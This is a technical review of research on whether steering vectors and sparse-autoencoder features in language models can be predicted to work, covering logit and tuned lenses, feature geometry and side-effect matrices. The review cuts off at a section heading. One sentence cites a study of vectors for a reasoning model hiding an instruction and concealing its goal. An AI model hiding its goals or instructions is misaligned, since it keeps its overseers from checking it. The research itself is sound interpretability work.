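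### The logit lens

Normally the output matrix multiplies only the final residual stream. In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, applied it to earlier layers as well. This is the logit lens:

lens(hₗ) = W · norm(hₗ)

W is the output matrix, and norm is the rescaling just before it. The result is a score for every token, as if the model had stopped at layer l. Billa tried this on Gemma-2-2B with sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The correct next word never ranked first before layer 18, but ranked first for 60 per cent of the prompts at layer 20 and 71 per cent at layer 24.

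The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Their tuned lens first applies a separately trained linear correction to each layer's activation.

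### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile consists of three numbers per layer:

- Linear accuracy, A, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first.
- The probe gap shows how much more a nonlinear method can find. Billa trains a small network to correct the activation before the lens reads it, then subtracts A from the new accuracy. For geography questions, the best accuracy rose from 0.28 to 1.00, a gap of 0.72.
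- Sensitivity, λ, is the response to a random push. Billa adds a random vector 1 per cent as long as the activation, divides the change in the output scores by the length of the push, and averages over ten such vectors.

A is the main predictor. Computing it for all layers adds about 10 per cent to the computation needed to run the model on the prompts.

### Why alignment should matter

Write C for the logit lens, so that C(h) is the list of token scores for h. Billa's argument is that

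C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

If C(v) favours the target token, adding v should make that token more probable. A indirectly measures whether C(v) favours the target. If the lens maps activations for European countries to "Europe" and activations for the other countries to "Asia", the difference between the two groups' average activations should point from one word to the other.

The approximation assumes linearity in two places. The rescaling step divides a vector by its own size, so C(v) doesn't depend on the length of v. The bigger assumption comes from skipping every layer between the steered layer and the output. In the first-order argument, this means replacing the Jacobian of those layers with the identity matrix.

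Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested how much of a steering vector's effect comes from its alignment with the output vocabulary. They steered three models from calling one software tool to calling another. Then they removed the parts of each vector that point towards the output directions of the 15 tool names, and rescaled the rest to the vector's original length. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 tool pairs still switched. At the middle layers they examined, 92 to 100 per cent of the switches still worked. This alignment therefore explains steering at the last layer but very little of it at the middle layers.

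Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which approximates the layers that the logit lens skips with their average Jacobian over 1,000 prompts. It revealed meaningful words at earlier layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Nobody appears to have tested whether the Jacobian lens predicts steerability.

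### Which concepts can be steered?

Billa built 25 concept families, each with two one-word answers, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid. The two answers in a family had about the same number of prompts, and all families used similar templates. For each family, Billa compared the highest A at any layer with the largest rise in the target's probability, ΔP. The table shows the rank correlations, with the number of families in brackets.

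| Model | All families | Only families with A above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

The middle column includes many concepts with an A close to zero and almost no steering effect. These concepts inflate the correlation, because a descriptor could score well just by separating them from the rest. Without them, the correlation stays high on three models but falls to about 0.5 on the other two, where so few families remain that it could be due to chance.

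Identifying concepts that steering is unlikely to affect is still useful. On Gemma-2-2B, all eight families with an A below 0.05 had a ΔP of less than one percentage point, compared with one of the 12 families above 0.1. Billa recommends giving up on a concept below 0.05 and going ahead above 0.1, but chose these thresholds partly using results from this model.

The correlation also depends on how similar the families are. Billa first tried five mixed families (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies), which differ in prompt format, number of possible answers and number of examples, and found a correlation of only 0.18. Billa attributes this to the differences in format, and the matched families support that explanation. But someone steering an assortment of concepts is closer to the mixed case. QSAR has the same problem when researchers pool compounds from different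 chemical series.

The exception above 0.1 was parity, where the answers are "even" and "odd". Its A was 0.27, but steering towards "odd" had almost no effect. The steering vector did not point at "odd", which ranked below 13,000th out of some 256,000 tokens in C(v). A can be misleading here because a model that always writes "even" is right half the time. With two balanced answers, A can reach 0.5 even if the lens doesn't distinguish them. No family on Gemma-2-2B scored above 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, the continent family reached about 0.7, which does require distinguishing the answers.

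Billa's other example of a failure is gender, with the answers "he" and "she". In this case C(v) did point at "she", but Billa says there was little room for improvement because the word already had a probability of about 0.4. Gender may not be a failure, though, because the discussion gives a ΔP of 0.012 while the full list of families gives 0.151, the third-largest effect on that model.

The correlations also don't establish that steering works because of alignment. If it did, the target's score in C(v) should predict ΔP better than A does, but its predictions were somewhat worse (0.73 to 0.84 on three models, against 0.86 to 0.90 for A). C(v) doesn't include the length of v, which Billa lists for ten families on Gemma-2-2B. Across those ten, length has a rank correlation of 0.68 with ΔP, compared with 0.55 for A. Ten families are too few to tell which is the better predictor, but longer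 vectors may account for part of the result, as they did for separation.

### Which layer?

Within a concept family, A and ΔP correlated at 0.63 to 0.92 across layers. Both tend to rise in later layers, so depth explains part of the correlation. When Billa held depth constant on Gemma-2-2B, a correlation of 0.51 remained.

The next table shows how much of the best layer's effect three rules for choosing a layer achieved on that model. The first rule uses the layer where the raw lens is most accurate, and the second does the same with the tuned lens. The third always uses the second-to-last layer.

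| Family | Raw lens | Tuned lens | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Word transformations | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Analogies | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% | 92% |
| Geography | 0% | 100% | 79% |

Choosing the layer with the raw lens failed for geography because A peaked at the last layer, where steering had almost no effect. With the last layer excluded, as Billa does elsewhere, the raw lens identifies the best layer for geography too. The fixed rule is then only slightly worse than the lens, and it requires no measurement. Steering at the lens's chosen layer worked much better than steering at the middle layer, Billa's main comparison, but much of that advantage comes from using a later layer. The evidence is also limited for analogies and word transformations, where the target groups had only three and four prompts.

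Billa attributes the raw lens's success to the fact that the model applies its output matrix to the added vector without the tuned lens's correction. The tuned lens detects answers two to five layers earlier than the raw lens, often before steering becomes effective. It also learns to predict the final output from cues that accompany the answer, and adding such a cue may not make the model produce the answer.

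Surprisingly, sensitivity (λ) correlated more strongly with ΔP than A did in three of the five families (−0.99 against 0.72 for arithmetic). Billa interprets a high λ as a sign that a representation is unstable and that steering it has unpredictable effects. But λ may also partly measure depth, since a change made at an early layer passes through more layers that can amplify it.

### When a probe finds the concept but steering fails

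Billa also trained an ordinary linear probe on each layer. The probes classified more than 93 per cent of the prompts correctly at every layer, including the first, for all five mixed families, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering at the layer with the most accurate probe achieved only 1 per cent of the best possible effect for sequences, but 87 per cent for arithmetic.

The probe's 93 per cent accuracy is less impressive if it had to separate the same groups that Billa used to build the steering vectors, because always guessing the larger group would then be right for 98 per cent of the sequence prompts. The finding still fits the *AXBENCH* results, where probes detected concepts almost perfectly but steered poorly.

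Billa distinguishes three regimes:

| Nonlinear probe finds the answer | Logit lens finds it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No steering method will work |
| Yes | No | Difference-of-means steering fails, but other methods might work |
| Yes | Yes | Difference-of-means steering works |

Billa suggests SAE features for the middle regime but did not test them. It is also hard to be sure that a concept belongs in that regime. The nonlinear probe got every geography question right, while the model got only 60 per cent right, so the probe may have learned some answers during its own training.

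*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a possible example of the middle regime. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer on medical questions that it usually gets right. A linear probe could tell these failures from correct answers with up to 81.5 per cent accuracy, but none of 29 fixed steering configurations reliably corrected them. For individual questions, the probe's confidence did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002). A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

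Liu blames the failure partly on poor alignment, because the steering vector's top tokens were nonsense such as "Knight" and "hra". Poor alignment can't be the whole explanation, since some vectors with equally meaningless top tokens steer very well.

### Steering without a readable answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that steering mostly worked even where the logit lens failed, contrary to the paper's initial expectation. The study used function vectors, which make a model perform a task. Nadaf computed each vector by averaging the activations on prompts with 15 worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, and subtracting the average on prompts without examples.

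Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, for 72 combinations. He counted steering as successful if more than 10 per cent of the resulting answers were correct. He counted the lens as successful if its top ten tokens at its best layer included the correct one for more than 10 per cent of the prompts.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

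Predictions based on the lens would have been right in 59 cases, while always predicting success would have been right in 68. The lens failed most strikingly on capitals with Llama-3.1-8B, where steering at layer 4 gave 88 per cent correct answers but the lens had the right capital in its top ten for at most 5.6 per cent of the prompts. Even function vectors that were over 90 per cent accurate had top tokens like "deo" and "aber".

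The two studies test different kinds of vector. Billa's vectors each push towards one particular word, so they must eventually raise that word's score. A function vector for capitals has to produce "Paris" on one prompt and "Tokyo" on another, so it can't contain the answer, and later layers have to work it out. This also explains why function vectors worked best at early layers, mostly 2 to 8, while answers became readable only from about layer 22. Using the lens to choose a layer would have led to a late one, where function vectors worked less well.

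Nadaf also trained nonlinear probes on the ten cases where steering succeeded and the lens failed, and they recovered the answer in five. To check whether the probes had merely learned which answers are common, Nadaf trained a second set on shuffled answers. For the colours of objects, the original probes had the right colour in their top ten 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but the probes trained on shuffled answers did at least as well. The same check would be useful for Billa's nonlinear probe.

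The model's accuracy without examples or steering is a simpler descriptor and may predict steering success about as well as the lens. In Nadaf's experiments, this accuracy correlated with steering success at 0.72 to 0.87. Billa similarly found that A was close to zero on most prompts the model answered wrongly. The lens may therefore partly measure whether the model can do the task.

### Personas and style

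A is undefined for targets such as a formal tone or a persona, which have no single correct next token. Billa proposes using the first token of the answer, averaging A over several tokens, or adding up the probabilities of a set of suitable words. None of these has been tested systematically. For refusal, Pinto kept Billa's measure but checked whether the lens's top token belonged to a fixed set of refusal and compliance tokens.

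In Billa's refusal experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, steering success across eight layers had a correlation of 0.945 with how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. This supports separation as a predictor but provides little evidence about alignment with the vocabulary.

Behavioural vectors sometimes align with recognisable words. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined vectors extracted from fine-tuned models. For a model trained to behave safely, many of the vector's top tokens were words about caution. These tokens became less interpretable at roughly the same layers where steering became less effective. The vectors for the study's other tasks did not appear interpretable. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026), vectors for hiding an instruction had coherent top tokens only from about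 layer 30 onward. Those tokens referred to the system prompt and to following instructions strictly, and were unrelated to the goal the model was hiding.

Late layers may also be the wrong place to steer behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues got their best results around layer 13 of 32, but A stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80 per cent of the layers in all four transformers that Billa compared. The output language is also a property of a whole text, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that the best layer for steering it varied with the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch.

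## Can the geometry of a sparse autoencoder predict how its features steer?

Within a single SAE, the geometry predicts moderately well which features will act consistently and which will need strong steering. A feature's apparent meaning is a poorer guide, and the best methods for picking features to steer with rely on a short steered run.

SAE features suit this kind of prediction better than vectors made from contrast pairs. The main studies of separation compared fewer than 40 behaviours or datasets, each with its own training examples. One SAE supplies thousands of vectors from the same training run and layer, which makes them easier to compare and leaves enough to set some aside for testing. In many SAEs the decoder directions also have the same length, so steering at a given strength changes the activations by the same amount for every feature. Differences in vector length then can't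 inflate the correlations, as they may have for difference-of-means vectors.

Nobody designed a feature to produce a particular behaviour, so there is no intended effect to measure. Duan therefore measures how tidy an effect is, whatever the effect is. Khan and colleagues instead choose one behaviour, refusal, and test only features related to it.

### Descriptors of a feature

| Descriptor | How to compute it | Needs |
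|---|---|---|
| Decoder crowding | Average cosine between the feature's decoder direction and the most similar other decoder directions | Weights |
| Encoder and decoder norm | Lengths of the feature's two directions | Weights |
| Direct-logit footprint | Multiply the decoder direction by the output matrix, then measure the size and spread of the resulting token scores | Weights |
| Firing frequency | Share of passages on which the feature is active | Ordinary text |
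| Co-activation | How often other features fire when this one does | Ordinary text |

The footprint resembles Billa's application of the output matrix to a steering vector, but it doesn't identify which tokens score highly. It measures only how large the scores are and whether a few tokens account for most of the total.

For example, a dictionary might have three decoder directions of length 1: a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (0, −1). The cosine of any two is their dot product, which is 0.8 for a and b, 0 for a and c, and −0.6 for b and c. Duan ignores the minus signs when averaging each direction's cosines with its two neighbours, so the crowding is 0.4 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.3 for c. Khan and colleagues keep the signs, so their measure, neighbour density, would be 0.4 for a, 0.1 for b and −0.3 for c. That makes a the most crowded instead of b. The two measures should differ less in a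 real dictionary, where the average is over the 50 nearest of many thousands of directions and few of those 50 are likely to have negative cosines.

Each choice fits what its study measures. Adding b pushes the activation towards a and away from c, and Duan counts both as disturbances. But the sign matters to Khan and colleagues, because a feature that pushes the model away from refusal doesn't produce refusals. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched learned directions to known features by absolute cosine, then steered as if every match were positive, without checking the sign. In one test model the match was negative, and the measured effect of steering was exactly zero.

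### Predicting stability and collateral spread

Duan sampled 300 features from a publicly available SAE for each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, excluding features that fire almost never or almost always. Duan then added each feature's decoder direction at strength 1 to the last token of three kinds of passage, with 16 passages of each kind: those on which the feature fired most strongly, random ones, and those on which it fired weakly or not at all.

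The first endpoint is stability. Let Δᵢ be the list of changes that steering causes in the token scores on passage i. Then

stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, average Δ)

A feature that shifts the scores in the same direction on every passage has a stability of 1. Absolute stability drops the minus signs from the cosines. If a feature shifts the scores in one direction on two passages and in exactly the opposite direction on a third, the cosines are 1, 1 and −1, so its stability is 0.33 but its absolute stability is 1.

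The second endpoint is collateral spread. Duan runs a second SAE one to four layers later and counts how many of a fixed panel of its features change by more than 0.05. The main version divides this count by the size of the change in the token scores, because a feature that did almost nothing would otherwise get a low spread score.

Duan made the forecasts with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients and so works better when descriptors overlap. The values for each fifth of the features were predicted from a regression fitted to the rest (five-fold cross-validation). The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. "Combined" includes geometry, co-activation, the direct-logit footprint and how often a feature fires, but not how strongly it fires.

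| Setting | Endpoint | Frequency only | Geometry only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Stability | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2-small | Collateral count | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | Stability | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-70M | Collateral count | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Stability | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Collateral count | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
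| Llama-3.1-8B | Stability | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collateral count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Averaged over eight endpoints, the combined descriptors beat firing frequency by 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. Frequency is easy to beat, however, because it predicts almost nothing. Over a better baseline, how strongly a feature fires, the gains were 0.25, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.39, in the same order.

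In GPT-2, crowding was the best single descriptor of collateral spread (ρ = 0.466), which is consistent with the first-order argument. But it was not the best descriptor in the other settings.

Neither endpoint involves generated text, and steering at strength 1 hardly changed what the models would have written. Duan reports the divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities for GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. The divergences in the screening test below imply that steering moved, on average, no more than about 6 percentage points of probability in Pythia and 3 in the other two. Changing a model's behaviour usually takes stronger steering, for which the first-order formula is less accurate, so these correlations may be better than a user would get in practice.

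### Screening features that have not been steered

Duan also tested whether the forecasts can help someone choose features. Duan fitted a regression to predict a cleanliness score, which is high for features with high absolute stability and low collateral spread relative to the size of their effect. The regression was then used to rank held-out features. Duan picked a "clean" group from the top of the ranking and a "messy" group from the bottom, with similar predicted effect sizes, and steered both on new passages.

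| Setting | Features per group | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 32 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The screen improved both stability and collateral spread only in GPT-2. It improved stability in Pythia and collateral spread in Llama and, slightly, in Gemma. It used geometry alone for GPT-2 and the combined descriptors for the other three models. In GPT-2, a clean feature disturbed 12.1 later features on average, and a messy one disturbed 15.1.

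The random control group that Duan also steered is a more useful comparison than the bottom-ranked features, because a user without a forecast would pick features at random. In GPT-2, clean features were only 0.03 better than random ones on stability, and their lower collateral spread (3.49 against 3.83) was not statistically significant. In Gemma, random features scored 0.434 on collateral spread, nearly the same as clean ones. So the Gemma screen identified some features to avoid but none that were better than average.

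The poor result for stability in Gemma may be because there was little stability to find. With the minus signs kept, the clean features scored 0.096 and the messy ones 0.077. If each feature was steered on all 256 new passages, effects in unrelated directions would score about 1/√256, or 0.06. The clean features did score higher than the messy ones on this version of the measure, but the difference was only borderline significant.

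Duan repeated the GPT-2 test at strengths of 0.5 and 2. The clean features were about equally stable at all three strengths, but their advantage on collateral spread was no longer significant at a strength of 2.

### Crowded features need less strength

Khan and colleagues measured the steering strength at which a feature raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points, which is closer to what users want. They compared this strength with neighbour density and with the highest cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and any other. Both were negatively correlated with the required strength, so crowded features tended to need weaker steering.

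The table shows the results for neighbour density. The second column of correlations and the last column both leave out features that never reached the threshold at any tested strength. The last column gives the AUROC from the combined analysis of the descriptors. The AUROC is the probability that a forecast ranks a random easy feature (one that needs a strength of 3 or less) ahead of a random hard one, and guessing gives 0.5.

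| Model, layer and dictionary size | ρ, all features | ρ, responsive features only | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, 16,000 | −0.206 | −0.288 | 0.610 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22, 16,000 | −0.222 | −0.512 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, 65,000 | −0.394 | −0.435 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20, 16,000 | −0.523 | −0.546 | 0.822 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15, 131,000 | −0.188 | −0.188 | 0.653 |

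The paper emphasises the correlations for responsive features, but a user choosing among untested features doesn't know which ones will respond, so the correlations for all features are the better guide. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, 27 of the 100 features never reached the threshold, and including them cuts the correlation by more than half. The relationship disappeared at a deeper layer of that model, and on Qwen3-8B density was no help in ranking the responsive features.

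The highest cosine did about as well as density, reaching −0.490 on Gemma-2-9B and −0.266 at layer 15 of Llama. Co-activation was a poor predictor, but the test was weak because, in the Gemma-2-9B experiment, 59 of the 75 features never fired on the 99 prompts used to measure co-activation.

On the larger Gemma-2-2B dictionary, Khan and colleagues also compared density with a simple steering test, the change in refusals at strength 1, as predictors of the required strength. The test's correlation with the required strength was −0.339, weaker than the −0.435 for density. Most features have probably not begun to act at strength 1, so the test gives little information about how much strength they need.

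Their method still relies partly on steering. They first picked the 300 features that fired more often on harmful prompts than on neutral text. Then they amplified each one and discarded those that hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities. The density ranking therefore applies only to features that had already passed a steering test. In Llama, all 300 features passed, so the filter changed nothing, and the correlations were also weakest there.

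Khan and colleagues explain the result by co-recruitment. Steering with a feature also moves the activation along similar directions, and if these promote refusal too, a lower steering strength should be enough. On Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easy features had an average cosine of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because the refusal direction is the average of the selected features' decoder directions. A feature in the middle of that group will tend to have neighbours that point towards the group's average, whether or not those neighbours cause refusals.

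The user adds the same αv whether or not a feature has neighbours, so by the first-order formula, crowding can only help if the later layers are sensitive to that part of the space. For a different behaviour, a crowded neighbourhood might be full of features unrelated to the target.

Together with Duan's result for GPT-2, this suggests a trade-off in which steering crowded features takes less strength but disturbs more of the model. Nobody has measured both on the same features, and Khan and colleagues call this the most important open question about their method.

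### Does a feature's meaning predict its effect?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether a feature's label, which describes the text that makes it fire, is a good guide to steering. For each feature they listed the 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for its decoder direction. They then computed two scores:

input score = share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on its list

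output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability, after steering minus before steering

The output score uses whichever listed token ranks highest. If steering raises that token's probability from almost zero to 0.8 and moves it to first place, the score is about 0.8.

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are all forms of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

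Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In general, features in the first half of the model had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. This may help explain why, in *AXBENCH*, choosing the feature that best detects a concept did not improve steering. A feature that detects a concept well often helps the model process its input, and amplifying it only makes the model behave as if it had read a word for that concept.

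Computing the output score requires steering the model, so the score is not a static descriptor. Arad and colleagues amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and read the next-token probabilities. This takes one steered pass per feature, far less computation than generating and judging hundreds of answers. The input score is static, since it needs only weights and recorded activations. A high input score is mainly a reason to avoid a feature.

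Depth is also static, and choosing features from later layers gives part of the gain that choosing them by output score does. Arad and colleagues counted how often listed tokens appeared in 20-token continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for features from all layers and about 0.8 for features from later layers. Keeping only features with very high output scores raised it to 1.1 to 1.4. This measure is biased towards the output score because both depend on the same list of tokens.

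*AXBENCH* provides a more independent test, since a judge model scores whole answers. Arad and colleagues report two- to threefold improvements on it, but they compare their filtered features with the scores that Wu and colleagues had published. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, the unfiltered features already beat those published scores. Compared with these unfiltered features, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filter also drops every concept whose feature scores too low, so the higher average covers fewer concepts, and filtering doesn't help with steering towards the dropped ones.

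### More interpretable dictionaries

A related question is whether SAEs with more understandable features are also better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 90 SAEs, trained on three models with five architectures and six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once). A judge model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions, and the steering score comes from the *AXBENCH* procedure.

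Across the 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order on both scores minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was therefore also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time.

Part of that link seems to come from sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with matched sparsity, τ averaged 0.165, with a confidence interval that included zero. It was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, but −0.22 among those with about 520. The study compares entire dictionaries, so it can't show whether the most interpretable feature within a dictionary is the best one to steer with.

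Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Like the output score, this requires running the model with steering applied. The selected features had average steering scores of 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 for features selected by output score. These are gains of 41, 37 and 13 per cent. The paper's headline figure is 52.5 per cent, perhaps because it averages the gains of individual SAEs. For each SAE, they also tried several groups of features and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates the method's scores.

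The paper concludes from the drop in τ to −0.069 that interpretability and usefulness become unrelated among the selected features. But this τ measures the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the near-zero correlation doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

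### Features without a consistent effect

All these forecasts assume that a feature has a typical effect to predict. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this assumption for three SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes an active feature from the SAE's reconstruction and records how the token scores change. It repeats this on up to 64 prompts and classifies the feature by whether the changes point roughly the same way, spread over a few directions, or spread over so many that no simple pattern fits.

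Hoang and colleagues compared value-like features, which carry a fact such as which country a city is in, with pointer-like features, which support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word.

Of the 239 pointer-like selections, only three had a single direction of effect and three more had effects in a few directions. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the categories. This is expected, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different tokens each time. Even so, removing nine of these features from one SAE cut accuracy on a word-matching task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

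Value-like features had more structure. Depending on the SAE, between 14 and 36 per cent of those with enough data had effects that were concentrated in a few directions or followed a looser low-dimensional pattern. But only 25 of 10,632 had effects along a single direction. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might favour "Japan" in one prompt and "Spanish" in another.

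Duan's very low stability scores for Gemma-2-2B come from the same layer, so two different kinds of intervention show the same problem there. Knowing a feature's role before steering may therefore help, because a fixed vector controls an operation like copying poorly, even when the feature's label is clear.

These results don't rule out useful steering with such features. Removing a feature takes away only what it was contributing, which can be much less than steering adds. Both studies also define consistency by the scores of individual tokens. A feature for formal writing could raise the score of "regarding" in one sentence and "therefore" in another. Its effect would look diffuse by this measure, even though a reader would see both sentences become more formal.

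## Can side effects on other behaviours be forecast?

Researchers can forecast from the unsteered model alone whether steering will raise or lower another behaviour, somewhat more accurately than by guessing. They are worse at forecasting the size of the change. If they have already measured the side effects of similar steering vectors, using those measurements as the forecast is usually more accurate.

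Side effects are common enough to make forecasting worthwhile. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of controlling a model, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. It measured the intended effect alongside damage to fluency, knowledge, maths, truthfulness and other qualities, and the damage generally grew with the intended effect. Any steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also did more damage than that prompt. *SteeringSafety* (2025), an earlier benchmark, measures how steering one safety behaviour shifts others, but both benchmarks require steering the model first.

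### How 67 behaviours affect each other

Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours, including empathy, using analogies and asking clarifying questions. They made a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer of each model (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). A side effect can be seen only on prompts where the behaviour could appear, so they used 16 prompts from each of six situations, such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector and prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths, or about 128,000 answers per model.

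A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each steered behaviour i and measured behaviour j, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores on each prompt and averaged the slopes over the prompts. They then calculated

effect of i on j = average slope × width of the strength range

The strength range is the widest range of steering strengths over which the text stays fluent. If a score rises by 5 points per unit of strength and the strength range is 0.04 wide, the effect is 0.2 points. The cross-effect matrix contains these effects, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

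Some vectors did not reliably change the behaviour they were meant to steer, which left 52, 52 and 47 working vectors for the three models. Of the pairs tested, 33 to 50 per cent showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model offer more unsolicited suggestions. Steering along random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points.

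One pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in each model's matrix, with initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end and punchy and minimal answers at the other. Many of the vectors therefore partly control how much the model elaborates. Two checks suggest that this pattern does not simply reflect a judge that favours long answers. On unsteered answers, the strongest pattern in the same 67 scores explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance, and correcting the scores for the judge's usual response to length did not remove the original pattern. About half of the significant side effects lie mostly outside this pattern, so forecasting them requires knowing more than whether a vector makes answers longer.

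The judge's agreement with people is less certain. A second judge model ranked the answers almost identically (ρ = 0.93). One of the study's authors also rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, but the correlations between those ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the study's threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

### Why a symmetric measure falls short

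A common way to predict side effects is to compute the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. If the vectors for humour and informality point in similar directions, steering towards one should presumably increase the other.

But the side effect of one behaviour on another can depend on which of the two is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. When Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, both signs held in both halves at least 95 per cent of the time, so noise doesn't explain the asymmetry.

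The cosine of A with B is the same as the cosine of B with A, so it gives the same forecast for both effects and must get one of two opposite signs wrong. A forecast can avoid this by using separate directions for writing a behaviour and for reading it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the directions are:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

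The effect of steering on a behaviour is the dot product of the steering vector and that behaviour's probe:

effect of A on B = (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5

effect of B on A = (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5

Each of the two steering vectors raises its own target behaviour by 1. The cosine between them is 0, which would suggest that neither affects the other's target behaviour.

Some behaviours in real models also require one direction for detection and another for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the direction that steered the output format also detected it almost perfectly. The direction that steered hallucination was a mediocre detector of it, scoring about 0.7 where 0.5 is chance, although a different direction detected hallucination perfectly.

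Asymmetry is only part of the problem with cosine similarity. Even if 26 per cent of pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could get 87 per cent of the signs right, because it can still get one sign right in each of those pairs.

### How much cosine similarity explains

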